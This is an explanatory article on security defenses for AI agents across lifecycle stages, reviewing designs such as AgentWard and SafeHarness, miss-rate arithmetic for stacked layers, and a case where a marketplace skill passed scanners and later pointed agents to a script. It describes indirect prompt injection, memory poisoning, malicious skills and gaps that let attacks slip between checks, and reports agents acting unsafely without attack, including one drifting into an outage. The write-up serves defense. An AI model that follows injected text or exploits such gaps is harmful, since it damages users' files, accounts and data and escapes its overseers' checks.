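# Agent failures that fall between the security defenses of different lifecycle stages

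## How an agent runs and where its defenses sit

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It reads a request, then picks a tool (such as a browser, file editor or email account) and reads the result, repeating these two steps until it has finished. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can reach files, accounts and the web, so it can delete a folder or send an email by mistake. Security researchers and vendors have responded by building separate defenses for different phases of the agent's operation.

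In *AGENTWARD*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's operation into five stages: initialization (or loading), input, memory, decision and execution. They built their prototype on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and that many 2026 security papers use as their test case. A layer is a defense attached to one stage, and a stack is several layers on the same agent. A handoff is the point where one stage passes content, stored state or a decision to the next.

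### One task, five stages

Suppose a user types "read this web page and update my calendar", and the page lists the dates of a conference.

In the loading stage, before the user types anything, the agent takes in configuration files, plugins, tool descriptions and skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that give it new abilities. For this task the agent needs a browser tool, a calendar skill and permission to write to the user's account. Loading produces a baseline of approved components and permissions that every later stage inherits. This baseline is the asset at risk, because a malicious skill, a compromised dependency or an overly broad permission corrupts it before any task begins. Defenders scan components, pin dependencies to fixed versions and verify where each component came from. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also recommends governing the repositories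 that distribute skills, since some skills fetch code remotely or conceal what they execute. A cryptographic signature helps verify a tool's origin, but signing involves no audit of how the tool behaves, as Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Practice lags behind this advice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of seven client programs for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most of them did no static validation to catch malicious instructions in tool descriptions.

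Then the agent opens the page, and the page's text joins the user's request in the model's context, the text the model is currently working from. Emails, files, search results and tool responses enter the same way. Because the model receives all of it as text, someone can hide instructions in the content and the agent may follow them, which is called indirect prompt injection. Input filters inspect the incoming material, then label its origin, quarantine it or rewrite the suspicious parts. The page's text then leaves this stage, possibly cleaned or tagged. Chu lists two weaknesses of these filters. They tend to assume an attacker who does not adapt, so they miss attacks expressed through meaning rather than telltale wording, and pattern-based injection detectors raise many false alarms.

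The agent keeps the current session in short-term memory, which it may compress when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. Long-term memory persists across sessions, partly in ordinary workspace files that hold the user's preferences and rules. Here the agent might record that the user attends this conference every year. The asset to protect is the agent's internal state, and the threat is a bad entry that keeps shaping behavior after the task ends. Defenses at this stage check each write and can approve it, keep it for the current session only, or mark it so that an operator can roll it back. Some schemes require agreement among several sources before committing an entry. According to Chu, this reduces throughput by about 15% and works only while more than half of the sources are honest.

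At the decision stage, the model combines the request, the available tools, the session history and any retrieved memories into a plan, such as creating three calendar entries with specific titles and times. The asset to protect is the match between what the user authorized and what the plan contains. Injected text or the model's own error can break that match. The usual defense is a reviewer that examines each proposed action before it runs. Google has built one for its Chrome agent, using a separate model isolated from untrusted content. According to Google's explanation, quoted by 9to5Google, this reviewer receives only metadata about the proposed action, never the raw web page, so the page cannot poison it directly. If the reviewer vetoes an action, the planning model tries again, and repeated failures return control to the user. Because the reviewer cannot see the page, it can judge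 whether a new calendar entry fits the request, but not whether the entry's date matches the one the organizers published.

Execution turns the plan into a calendar entry and a message telling the user about it. This stage takes a concrete action request and produces an effect on the outside world. The assets are the files, accounts and services the agent can reach, and the threats are unsafe commands, unauthorized changes and data sent to the wrong place. Defenders give the agent only the permissions it needs, run tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what they can touch), ask the user to approve risky steps and restrict outgoing traffic. Many also use an allowlist, a list of tools, commands or web domains that the agent may use without further checking. Google applies a version of this in Chrome by limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task. A sandbox limits damage,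 but the model can still follow an injected instruction using the tools it is allowed to use.

The calendar service's reply then comes back as new input, and the loop repeats. One task can therefore pass through the last four stages many times, relying on loading checks run before the task began.

### Other ways to draw the map

Nothing forces the number five. The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), published in May, found no binding standard yet, and each research group draws its own lines. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a paper in the IEEE/CAA Journal of Automatica Sinica, analyze OpenClaw by trust boundaries, the lines that untrusted influence crosses on its way into a more privileged context. They also arrive at five, but not the same five. Chu's survey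 divides the agent into seven architectural layers. The three schemes line up only roughly:

| Stage (Zhang and colleagues) | Nearest trust boundary (Ma and colleagues) | Nearest layer (Chu) |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Extension Supply-Chain | Ecosystem |
| Input | Channel-Access, External-Content | Tool Execution |
| Memory | Session-and-State | Memory |
| Decision | none | Cognitive |
| Execution | Tool-Execution | Tool Execution |
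| none | none | Foundation, Multi-Agent Coordination, Governance |

The mismatches matter to anyone who uses a map as a checklist. Ma and colleagues separate the channels through which people reach the agent from the outside content it fetches, while the five-stage map merges both into "input". They have no boundary for the decision stage, presumably because a model's reasoning doesn't cross a boundary between parties, so a designer who worked only from their list might overlook the need for a plan reviewer. Chu puts injected web content and the agent's outgoing tool calls in the same layer, but also covers messages between agents and the model's own weights.

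A fourth scheme, in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides an agent's operation into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, with no loading stage. Memory changes during learning, but the only control the paper's table lists for that stage is the logging that applies to every stage. The accompanying text does call for safe update rules.

One can also sort by where people find bugs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classified 470 security advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The interface for incoming channels accounted for 119 of them (25.3%), the distribution of plugins and skills for 28 (6.0%), and the agent's context window for 11 (2.3%). These figures count reported software flaws, not harm. The paper treats the context window as important despite its small share, because manipulation there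 happens at a layer above all of the runtime's policy enforcement.

### Where published defenses are missing

Chu's survey adds a second axis that the other schemes leave out, the time between planting an attack and the resulting harm. Harm may occur within a single model call (T1), later in the same session (T2), or in a later session through stored memory (T3). T4 has no session limit and covers triggers hidden in a model's weights and gradual drift with no planted payload. The seven layers and four time classes form 28 cells. Chu placed 116 papers from 2021 to 2026 in these cells, some in more than one, for 144 placements.

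The three outermost layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) at the two slowest time classes (T3 and T4) make up six of the grid's 28 cells (21%) but contain only nine placements (6.3%). Seven cells across the grid have no published defense, and Chu counts three of those as attacked: tool execution at T4, coordination at T4 and ecosystem at T3. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests T3 or T4, so there is no common test for defenses that claim to work over those time spans.

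The broad pattern is more believable than the individual cells. One person did all the coding, and Chu does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one, yet two of the three "attacked but undefended" cells rest on a single attack paper each. There may also be more than three such cells. The survey's table lists the foundation-model cells for T2, T3 and T4 as undefended and puts nine, four and six papers in them, though it does not separate attacks from other work. A cell can also be empty because of how work was classified. Chu recommends controls against triggers hidden in model weights, while the grid shows no defense for the foundation layer at T4. The survey covers only published defenses, so it leaves out any that companies run privately. Despite these limits, it still shows that researchers have concentrated on attacks that begin and end within one session,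 and have built their defenses for the same span.

### Gaps between layers

A gap between layers is a path to harm that no layer can detect on its own, even though each one correctly performs the check it was designed for. An ordinary miss is a failure within one layer, such as an input filter overlooking an injection of the kind it was built to catch, and the remedy is a better filter.

*CoSA* (2026), a study of how skills interact, locates the problem at the handoff and states it formally. Let Oᵢ be the output of one step and Iⱼ the input that the next step, oⱼ, expects. The failure condition is

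Compat(Oᵢ, Iⱼ) = 1 but C(Oᵢ) ⊭ SecPre(oⱼ).

The output fits the next step in format or meaning, but its recorded origin, sensitivity, authority and intended target, C(Oᵢ), do not satisfy the next step's security conditions, SecPre(oⱼ). In the calendar task, a date from the web page is valid input for the calendar tool, but the tool's input format has no field for whether a trustworthy source supplied it.

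Software components that pass validation individually can still misbehave together. Software engineers know this problem well, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to research from the 1990s and 2000s. The same problem arises readily in agents. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) built tasks in which harmless tools caused harm only when combined. Five scanners that examine tools one at a time detected none of it.

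Chu offers a proof of sorts, which follows almost directly from its assumptions. If a defense reads only one kind of material and an attack places its payload only in another, the defense receives the same input with or without the attack, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm either way. How isolated layers are in real systems remains an open question. Zhang and colleagues have their layers share risk notes to make them less isolated.

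One kind of gap occurs when something changes after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this flaw, known as time-of-check to time-of-use, in agents that validate a file or a service's response and then act on it after it has changed. On its benchmark of 66 tasks, three countermeasures together cut the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes follow-up work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, since a page can change between the agent's plan and its action. The same gap can last much longer, as when somebody scans a skill at installation and updates it a month later.

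State can also persist after the session in which a layer checked it. OpenClaw keeps workspace files between sessions, and *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes how a compromised tool can write content there that later returns to the agent's context. Chu explains that session-based monitoring fails here because planting the content looks like a normal write, the harm begins with a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

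A channel approved for one purpose can be used for another. Tool results are supposed to carry data, but most agents add them to the context without marking them as low-trust, so they can also carry instructions. Chu attributes every documented attack at the tool-execution layer to this defect. That is a sweeping claim to rest on one person's classification of the attacks, though the mechanism is well established. Outgoing channels have a similar weakness, because an allowlist approves a destination or tool without checking why the agent is using it. Permission checks that examine one call at a time will also pass a sequence of authorized calls whose combined effect exceeds what the user authorized.

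The remaining form of failure, in which no layer enforces an instruction, needs no attacker. Suppose the user adds, "don't move any existing appointments." That sentence enters the context as text. The calendar permission lets the agent edit appointments as well as create them, and the sandbox has no rule about appointments. Compliance depends on the model reading the sentence, giving it weight and still having it in context ten steps later, by which time the agent may have compressed the session.

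### The case for stacking layers

Every defense layer misses some dangerous cases, so the standard answer is to deploy several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) spells out the usually implicit arithmetic. A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and err independently, their joint miss rate, the share that gets past both, is p₁p₂. Two such layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%, and a third of the same quality would bring the figure to 0.1%, a reduction that is harder to achieve by improving a single detector.

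Adding a layer of defense does little against attacks that the layer can't detect. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented but plausible rates. An override typed directly by the user gets past the model's own refusals 40% of the time, an input classifier 30% of the time and an output filter 50% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 6% chance of getting past all three. For an injection hidden in a retrieved document, the model alone lets through 80%, and adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%, because the classifier never reads retrieved documents. In the same example, the two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

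Independence is the other condition. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two layers whose errors have correlation r:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate when the two errors are independent (r = 0). The second is their covariance, which is their correlation r multiplied by the standard deviation of each. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With two miss rates of 10%, the square root comes to 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09r. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging agents' actions, when an escalation to a human counts as a miss. At that correlation, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.0387, or about 4.9%.

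So out of every thousand dangerous actions, 49 get through instead of 10. The second layer still helps, since the first alone would have let through 100. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, correlation reduces the benefit of stacking layers but doesn't eliminate it, and a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits. But a system designed for 1% leakage would let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as planned.

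The same correlation between two layers' misses can indicate different degrees of overlap for different pairs of layers. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual rates, so the correlation can't reach 1 when the rates differ. For layers that miss 5% and 20%, the maximum correlation is about 0.46. A correlation of 0.43 between them gives a joint miss rate of about 4.7%, so the weaker layer catches almost nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports each correlation alongside its maximum.

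Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula applies only to two layers that judge the same input. Layers at different stages of an agent's lifecycle mostly judge different inputs. One examines a skill at installation, another a web page on arrival, and another a calendar call just before it runs. For a path that lies in a gap between layers, each layer's miss rate is effectively 100%, so the product is also 100%, regardless of correlation. Running several judges over the same thousand actions can measure how much their errors overlap, but it won't reveal the gaps, because no judge in such a test is given the whole path. Evidence of gaps comes mainly from incidents and from experiments that follow an attack across a handoff.

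## Three security designs built around the agent's lifecycle

In March and April 2026, several research groups published designs that put a defense at every stage of an agent's operation. The designs share the premise that a later defense can stop a threat that an earlier one misses. That holds only if more than one defense can detect the threat, and one of the March papers includes a table that lets readers check this.

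### Most threats get one layer

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 threats to OpenClaw and proposes five layers of defense. Its lifecycle stages match the five described above, except that it calls the memory stage "inference". In the paper's table of which layers mitigate which threats, ten threats have one layer each, five have two, and none has more.

The five threats with a second layer are leaked credentials, insecure configuration, malicious file parsing, manipulated tool selection and context drift, in which the agent gradually departs from the user's instructions over a long session. For four of them, the second layer is execution control. Prompt injection, memory poisoning and malicious plugins, which account for much of the research on agent attacks, have one layer each.

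For those threats, the layers divide the work and don't back each other up. According to the table, four of the five layers don't address prompt injection, so if the input layer misses 10% of injections, the whole stack does too. The other layers cover other threats but don't make an injection harder to carry out. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the architecture as providing "redundant protection" against a single point of failure.

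A more generous reading is that attacks can change from one listed threat into another, which gives the design some backup. For example, an injection that leads the agent to send out private files becomes data exfiltration, which has its own row in the table and a tick under execution control. Two of the paper's demonstrations show the limits of this backup. In one, a web page made the agent print text of the attacker's choosing instead of completing the task. In the other, a false rule planted in memory made the agent refuse a harmless request in later sessions. Neither involves a dangerous command or a suspicious transfer, so execution control would have little to act on.

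The ticks also show what each layer is meant to do. Deng and colleagues demonstrated five failures on OpenClaw, including one in which the agent drifted into causing an outage with no attacker present, but they didn't test the proposed layers against these failures.

### AgentWard and its risk markers

Six of the same researchers published AgentWard in April. It keeps the five-layer structure and adds rules for how the layers relate. The table shows what each layer reads, what it passes on, and how much of the layer the prototype implements.

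| Layer | Reads | Passes on | Implemented in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Scan (loading) | Skills, plugins, dependencies, configuration, permissions | Trust labels, warnings, an approved baseline | Checks for malicious skills and misconfiguration |
| Input Sanitization (input) | Messages, web pages, files, tool results | Origin tags, quarantine decisions, cleaned text, risk markers | Contamination check on tool results |
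| Cognition Protection (memory) | Memory writes, session summaries, workspace changes | Approval to store, limits to the current session, rollback markers | Anomaly check on changes to memory files |
| Decision Alignment (decision) | User's intent, accepted context, memory, proposed action | Alignment scores, risk tiers, rewritten or blocked plans | Review of the agent's responses by an LLM judge |
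| Execution Control (execution) | Action request, tool details, earlier warnings | Allow or deny, tighter permissions, sandbox rules, rollback | Pattern matching for dangerous commands |

One rule is zero trust, which means that every layer treats its input as possibly compromised, and a later layer can still block what an earlier one allowed. In the calendar task, even if a calendar skill passed the scan at loading, each of its calls would still be checked at execution.

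Zhang and colleagues also require the layers to use different mechanisms. If the layers all relied on similar detection logic, a single way around it could cause correlated failures across the stack. They want the layers to differ in their underlying principle, what they protect, what evidence they use and how they intervene. They think loading and execution need deterministic enforcement, while the three stages in between benefit from checks that interpret meaning.

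The layers also share their findings. When a layer detects something suspicious but lacks the evidence to block it, it adds a risk marker to a shared record, and later layers combine the marker with their own observations. Suppose the input layer flags the conference web page as unusual but finds no clear injection. The memory layer can then skip storing the page's content, the decision layer can give it less weight as a reason for a risky action, and the execution layer can withdraw some tools or ask the user for approval. When execution control stops an attack that earlier layers missed, those layers can use the pattern in future sessions. Information about origin and suspicion is now passed along with the content, which addresses the handoff problem that *CoSA* formalized.

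However, the shared record includes earlier judgments that something is safe, as well as warnings. Later stages inherit the baseline approved at loading, and the execution stage can inherit a "trusted-decision" marker from the decision stage. Under the zero-trust rule, a later layer must treat these as evidence and never as permission. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how much weight it should give such a marker.

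*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a parallel design for OpenClaw, with four layers, that compares the agent's reasoning with its behavior on the machine. It would intervene if, for example, an agent opened a network connection while reasoning about summarizing a file. Ying and colleagues call their design theoretical, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* also describes it as mainly a blueprint whose effectiveness in deployment needs broader validation. AgentWard, by contrast, exists as running code, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with two cases.

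In the first, a user installs a skill with a harmless description whose files contain disguised instructions. The loading layer detects that the description and the contents don't match. Because part of the evidence is concealed, the layer may not have enough to block the skill, so it records a warning instead. During an ordinary programming task, the agent then starts planning to read a sensitive file and send it elsewhere. The decision layer compares this plan with the user's original request and the earlier warning, and determines that it exceeds what the user authorized. The execution layer tightens the session's permissions and blocks the attempt to read the file.

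The second case starts with an injection in a web page or tool result that looks harmless enough to enter the agent's context. If the input layer flags the content as suspicious, it can warn the agent, temporarily restrict its tools or prevent the content from being saved. If the content still influences the session, the agent may try to write to files that OpenClaw loads in later sessions. The memory layer inspects this write and blocks it. If the write had succeeded, a later session might have loaded the planted text and tried to run commands that overload the machine, and the execution layer would have been the last layer able to stop them.

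The second case comes closer to real backup than anything in the earlier table, since three layers each have a chance to catch the same attack. But both cases are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe much of the second in terms of what a layer can do or what an attack may do next. They report no benchmark totals, no false-alarm rate, and no comparison with the markers switched off. In the first case, the decision layer might well have noticed a programming task turning toward sensitive files even without a warning from the loading layer.

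### Five layers on three hooks

The AgentWard prototype is a plugin for OpenClaw. Its five layers use three hooks, which are points where a program lets outside code run. The loading check runs before OpenClaw builds the model's prompt. The input and decision checks share a hook that fires before a message is saved. The input check examines tool results, and the decision check examines the model's own messages. The memory and execution checks share a hook that fires before a tool call. The execution check examines every call, but the memory check runs only when memory files are about to change. The full design also covers session summaries and reads from memory, but the prototype's listed checks include neither.

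Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how independent the layers are, so what follows is inferred from the architecture. Two layers on the same hook both depend on that hook firing and on an accurate description of the event. A single adapter collects events from all three hooks and converts them into a common format for all five layers, so a fault in the adapter could affect every layer, however different their detection methods are.

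When an early layer raises a warning, the shared record makes later layers stricter, which should lower the joint miss rate. If the early layer raises no warning, later layers apply their usual standards, so coordination helps most with cases that at least one layer already flags. Even if someone measured the miss rate of each AgentWard layer separately, multiplying the five rates wouldn't give the miss rate of the stack. Defenses can also interfere with one another, as later tests of 66 combinations showed.

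### SafeHarness

In *SAFEHARNESS*, also from April, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further than the AgentWard case studies and ran a large experiment. Their design builds four layers into the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and selects the model's input at each step. They argue that a filter outside the harness lacks context because it can examine the agent's next tool call but not the poisoned tool result that prompted it.

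They also match threats to layers, giving every threat a primary and a secondary defense. For both direct and indirect injection, for example, the input filter is the primary defense and the check on proposed actions is the secondary one. On paper, this provides the backup that is missing from most of the table in *Taming OpenClaw*.

The four layers are called Inform, Verify, Constrain and Correct, but they don't run in that order. At the start of a session, Constrain issues a capability token for each tool the agent may use. The token is a signed pass, which expired after 600 seconds or 50 uses in the experiment. Inform then filters the user's request and the conversation history. It strips hidden characters, looks for known injection phrases and sends any matching text to a language model, which keeps the facts and removes the instructions. It also gives each piece of content a provenance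 tag that records its source and trust level. User input starts at medium trust, tool results and retrieved documents start at low, and flagged content becomes untrusted.

When the model proposes a tool call, Constrain checks it first. The token must be valid, the tool's risk tier must be currently allowed, and the tool's description must still match a signature made when the tool was registered, which catches later alterations. Verify judges whether the action is safe only after these checks pass, so no language model is run on calls the agent has no permission to make. Verify's rules give the call a risk score between 0 and 1. Calls below 0.3 proceed and calls at 0.7 or above are blocked. An LLM judge assesses those in between, and if it is uncertain, a further prompt is used to determine whether the call more likely came from the user's intent or from an injection. After the tool runs,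 Inform filters the result before the model reads it.

Correct handles recovery. In the experiment, it took a snapshot of the files and the protected memory every three steps. If Verify diagnoses an injection, Correct restores the latest snapshot and lowers the agent's privileges by one level. Successive reductions remove destructive tools, then network access, then code execution and finally writing. Five safe actions in a row restore one level. Because the snapshot includes memory, a rollback also removes any poisoned entry written since. But a rollback can't recall an email that has already been sent.

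The layers influence one another much as AgentWard's do. Content tagged as untrusted sends the agent's next action to the LLM judge, even if the rules would have passed it. If more than 30% of the last 20 actions involved a violation, all later actions go to the judge too. But by default, the language-model checks don't run when the simpler checks find nothing. The language-model filter is applied only to text that the phrase matcher has flagged, and the LLM judge receives an action only if the rules score it at 0.3 or higher or an earlier alarm has raised the level of scrutiny. Lin and colleagues provide a setting that runs the language-model filter on all text, which takes more compute.

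They also argue that four layers are enough because the agent's cycle has four phases and each has exactly one guard. This shows that every stage is guarded, but not whether the guards can detect a path that runs between stages.

### What the SafeHarness experiment measured

The experiment used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark that uses simulated environments to test agents on risky tasks, some of which they should refuse. Lin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in its chat and reasoning modes in three kinds of agent: a single agent, an agent paired with a critic, and an agent that builds up a memory of skills. They tested each agent without an attack and under five attacks: malicious instructions in the task, poisoned tool results, altered tool descriptions, a fabricated conversation history, and a combination of these.

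SafeHarness was compared with an undefended agent and three simpler defenses: a written safety policy in the model's prompt, a filter on inputs and outputs, and a reimplementation of the approach of Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines pattern detection with an LLM audit of the agent's reasoning. The table gives the unsafe behavior rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent acted unsafely, excluding runs in which it never reached a safety-relevant decision. Each figure combines all six conditions.

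| Agent and mode | No defense | Safety policy | Input/output filter | LlamaFirewall approach | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, chat | 51.2% | 40.7% | 47.2% | 46.8% | 28.7% |
| Single, reasoning | 57.3% | 43.1% | 52.8% | 51.3% | 34.6% |
| With critic, chat | 45.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% | 39.7% | 26.3% |
| With critic, reasoning | 48.2% | 39.3% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 33.8% |
| Skill memory, chat | 62.0% | 54.2% | 59.3% | 56.7% | 39.2% |
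| Skill memory, reasoning | 61.8% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

SafeHarness had the lowest rate in every row. Compared with no defense, it reduced unsafe behavior by an average of 38% and the attack success rate by 42%, both in relative terms. The absolute drop in unsafe behavior ranged from 14.5 to 23.7 percentage points. The paper's text reports a drop of about 23 points for every agent in reasoning mode, but its table shows 14.5 for the agent with a critic.

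Lin and colleagues ordered the defenses by how deeply each is built into the agent, to test whether deeper integration makes the agent safer. The results don't follow that order, since the written policy, the shallowest defense, beat both the filter and the LlamaFirewall approach in all six rows. SafeHarness improved on the policy by 5.5 to 15 points, which is less than its gain over an undefended agent. For the agent with a critic in chat mode, SafeHarness also reduced task completion from 86.5% to 77.9%. That agent safely completed 62.3% of the attacked tasks with the written policy alone, compared with 59.4% with SafeHarness.

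The attack success rates also need careful reading. Lin and colleagues define the rate as the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeds, but the published figures equal the unsafe behavior rate multiplied by the completion rate. For the undefended single agent in chat mode, with malicious instructions in the task, 47.03% × 92.5% = 43.5%, which is the reported attack success rate. Apparently any unsafe run under attack counted as a success, whether or not the agent did what the attacker wanted.

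Even without an attack, the same agent behaved unsafely 47.7% of the time, slightly more than the 44.6% when tool results were poisoned. SafeHarness cut the no-attack rate to 31.8%, so a good part of its benefit comes from stopping dangerous actions the agent would have taken without an attack. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how well SafeHarness handles attacks that cross from one stage to another.

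The paper reports no ablation, a test that removes one layer at a time or disconnects the feedback between layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show which layer produced the safety gains, or whether the secondary defenses caught what the primary ones missed. Lin and colleagues nonetheless describe the feedback as especially valuable against combined attacks. The single-agent results offer some indirect support. The combined attack made this agent less safe than it was with no attack under every defense except SafeHarness, where unsafe behavior fell from 31.8% to 24.2% in chat mode. One would expect this drop if an obvious attack triggers closer checks on everything that follows.

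The agent with a skill memory doesn't fit this pattern. In chat mode with SafeHarness, its rate of unsafe behavior rose from 34.2% without an attack to 56.0% with a fabricated conversation history alone and 57.0% under the combined attack. SafeHarness left the most unsafe behavior when false information entered the agent's stored history.

SafeHarness may look better than it is because GPT-4o-mini served both as the judge inside it and as the grader of the finished runs. If the model fails to recognize some kind of unsafe action, it may let the action through and then mark the run as safe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges may share blind spots, and they added rule-based checks to the grading. They leave open the problem of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of SafeHarness's detection patterns.

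### CivicShield's combined attack success rate

None of these designs includes an estimate of how often an attack would get past all its defenses. Patil (2026) calculates one in *CivicShield* for a seven-layer design meant for government chatbots. Its layers follow a conversation instead of an agent's lifecycle, but the calculation applies the usual argument for stacking defenses.

The example is a crescendo attack, in which a user starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Four layers apply to it. Drawing on the literature, Patil estimates that such an attack has a 30% chance of passing a filter that analyzes meaning, 15% for a tracker that follows risk across the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for human reviewers. If the four fail independently, the combined rate is

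0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%.

That is about one success in 2,200 attempts. The human reviewers account for a factor of 20, but their number is also the least independent of the four. Apart from queries that always require human approval, reviewers see a conversation because the tracker or the anomaly detector flagged it. If all the automated layers miss the attack, the reviewers usually don't see it, and the combined rate is closer to 0.9%.

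Patil doesn't rely on independence alone. Three of the layers depend on interpreting language, so an attack that reads like an ordinary conversation could evade all of them. To allow for this, Patil moves the estimate from the independent result toward the miss rate of the weakest layer:

P = P_independent^(1−ρ) × P_weakest^ρ

Here ρ is an assumed correlation between 0 and 1. It sets the position between the two extremes and isn't the same quantity as the statistical correlation r used earlier. The published results don't match the formula, as a recalculation with the same inputs shows:

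| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Published combined rate | Rate given by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The published 8.2% is also impossible under Patil's own assumptions, because an attack that gets past all four layers has to get past the human reviewers, who miss only 5%. Still, both columns show how much the result depends on the layers failing independently. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined rate is 26 times the independent figure by the formula and 78 times by the published table.

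Patil argues that the real correlation between CivicShield's layers should be low because they borrow from different fields, including network security, immunology and aviation safety. Layers that examine different features of a conversation should fail on different attacks. AgentWard's call for differing mechanisms rests on the same reasoning. But the differences can easily shrink in practice. In the simulation Patil built to test four of the layers, five of the anomaly detector's six features come from the same kind of language analysis as the meaning filter. The sixth is the number of turns.

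In that simulation, the four layers detected 72.9% of 716 adversarial scenarios. The meaning filter was the only layer to detect 43.6% of them, compared with 1.1% for the pattern filter, 0.3% for the conversation tracker and 0.1% for the anomaly detector. Most of the scenarios were single messages, which give a conversation tracker little history to analyze. The stack detected all 40 crescendo attacks, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval includes miss rates of up to 9%, so the result is consistent with a miss rate of either 0.045% or 8.2%.

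CivicShield didn't block every attack it detected. To avoid refusing legitimate questions, it blocks a message flagged by the meaning filter only if another layer supports the finding or the filter flags more than one turn of the conversation. This reduced the false positive rate from 13.8% to 2.9%, but the simulation blocked only 29.3% of the adversarial scenarios. It flagged another 43.6% for closer checks by later layers, which weren't part of the simulation. The multiplication behind the 0.045% is valid only if any one layer can stop an attack on its own. When blocking requires two layers to agree, a miss by either one lets the attack continue.

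## Skills, plugins and approvals that were checked once and trusted afterwards

Approval at the loading stage is based on a skill, plugin or tool as it is that day, but the agent may keep using it for months. In most of the cases below, somebody checked a component or gave permission, and the agent later ran something that the check or permission hadn't covered.

### A skill that passed its scans and then changed

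In June 2026 the security firm AIR published the results of an experiment on real users. It had built a skill called brand-landingpage for interviewing people about their brand and then making a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers merged the submission after a few days, so the repository's stars made the skill look credible. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

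AIR also ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the scanners used by skills.sh, a public directory of skills. All of them marked it safe. These scanners examine the files in a package, and this package's files contained nothing malicious. For setup, the skill referred the agent to documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. At first that address led to Google's real documentation. Once the skill had spread widely, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

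Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced a malicious skill's submission, review and file on GitHub. The skill was competently written, and Hoppe argues that its setup instructions would have been good practice in an honest skill. The only thing wrong was who owned the documentation address, so to notice the problem a reviewer would have needed to know where Google hosts Stitch.

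The scanners ran before installation, when the malicious page didn't exist yet. Even a scanner that followed the link then would have found Google's documentation. The agent read the new page later, during a task, following a skill that the user had already installed. AgentWard's skill scan runs at loading and would have checked the same clean files.

Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past Cisco's scanner, all three scanners on skills.sh and the detector at ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes. These were ordinary misses because the evidence was in the packages, whereas better scanning of the package would not have caught AIR's skill.

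AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. AIR is the only source for all three claims. The firm counted agents by the emails its script sent back, so nobody else can check the total, and The Hacker News notes that the report also promoted AIR's own managed marketplace. The count leaves out any agent on which a sandbox or a cautious model stopped the script, so it doesn't measure how often later layers helped. The method is better supported, because the submission is public and the scanners do check only the package.

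None of the scanner makers or marketplaces appears to have replied publicly. The skill was still in the marketplace repository when Hoppe wrote on September 23, three months after AIR's report. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills which fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after vetting. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, OpenClaw is separately responding to malicious skills on ClawHub by working with NVIDIA to run NVIDIA's analysis tool on every skill. If that tool also reads only the submitted files, it will also miss outside content that changes after vetting.

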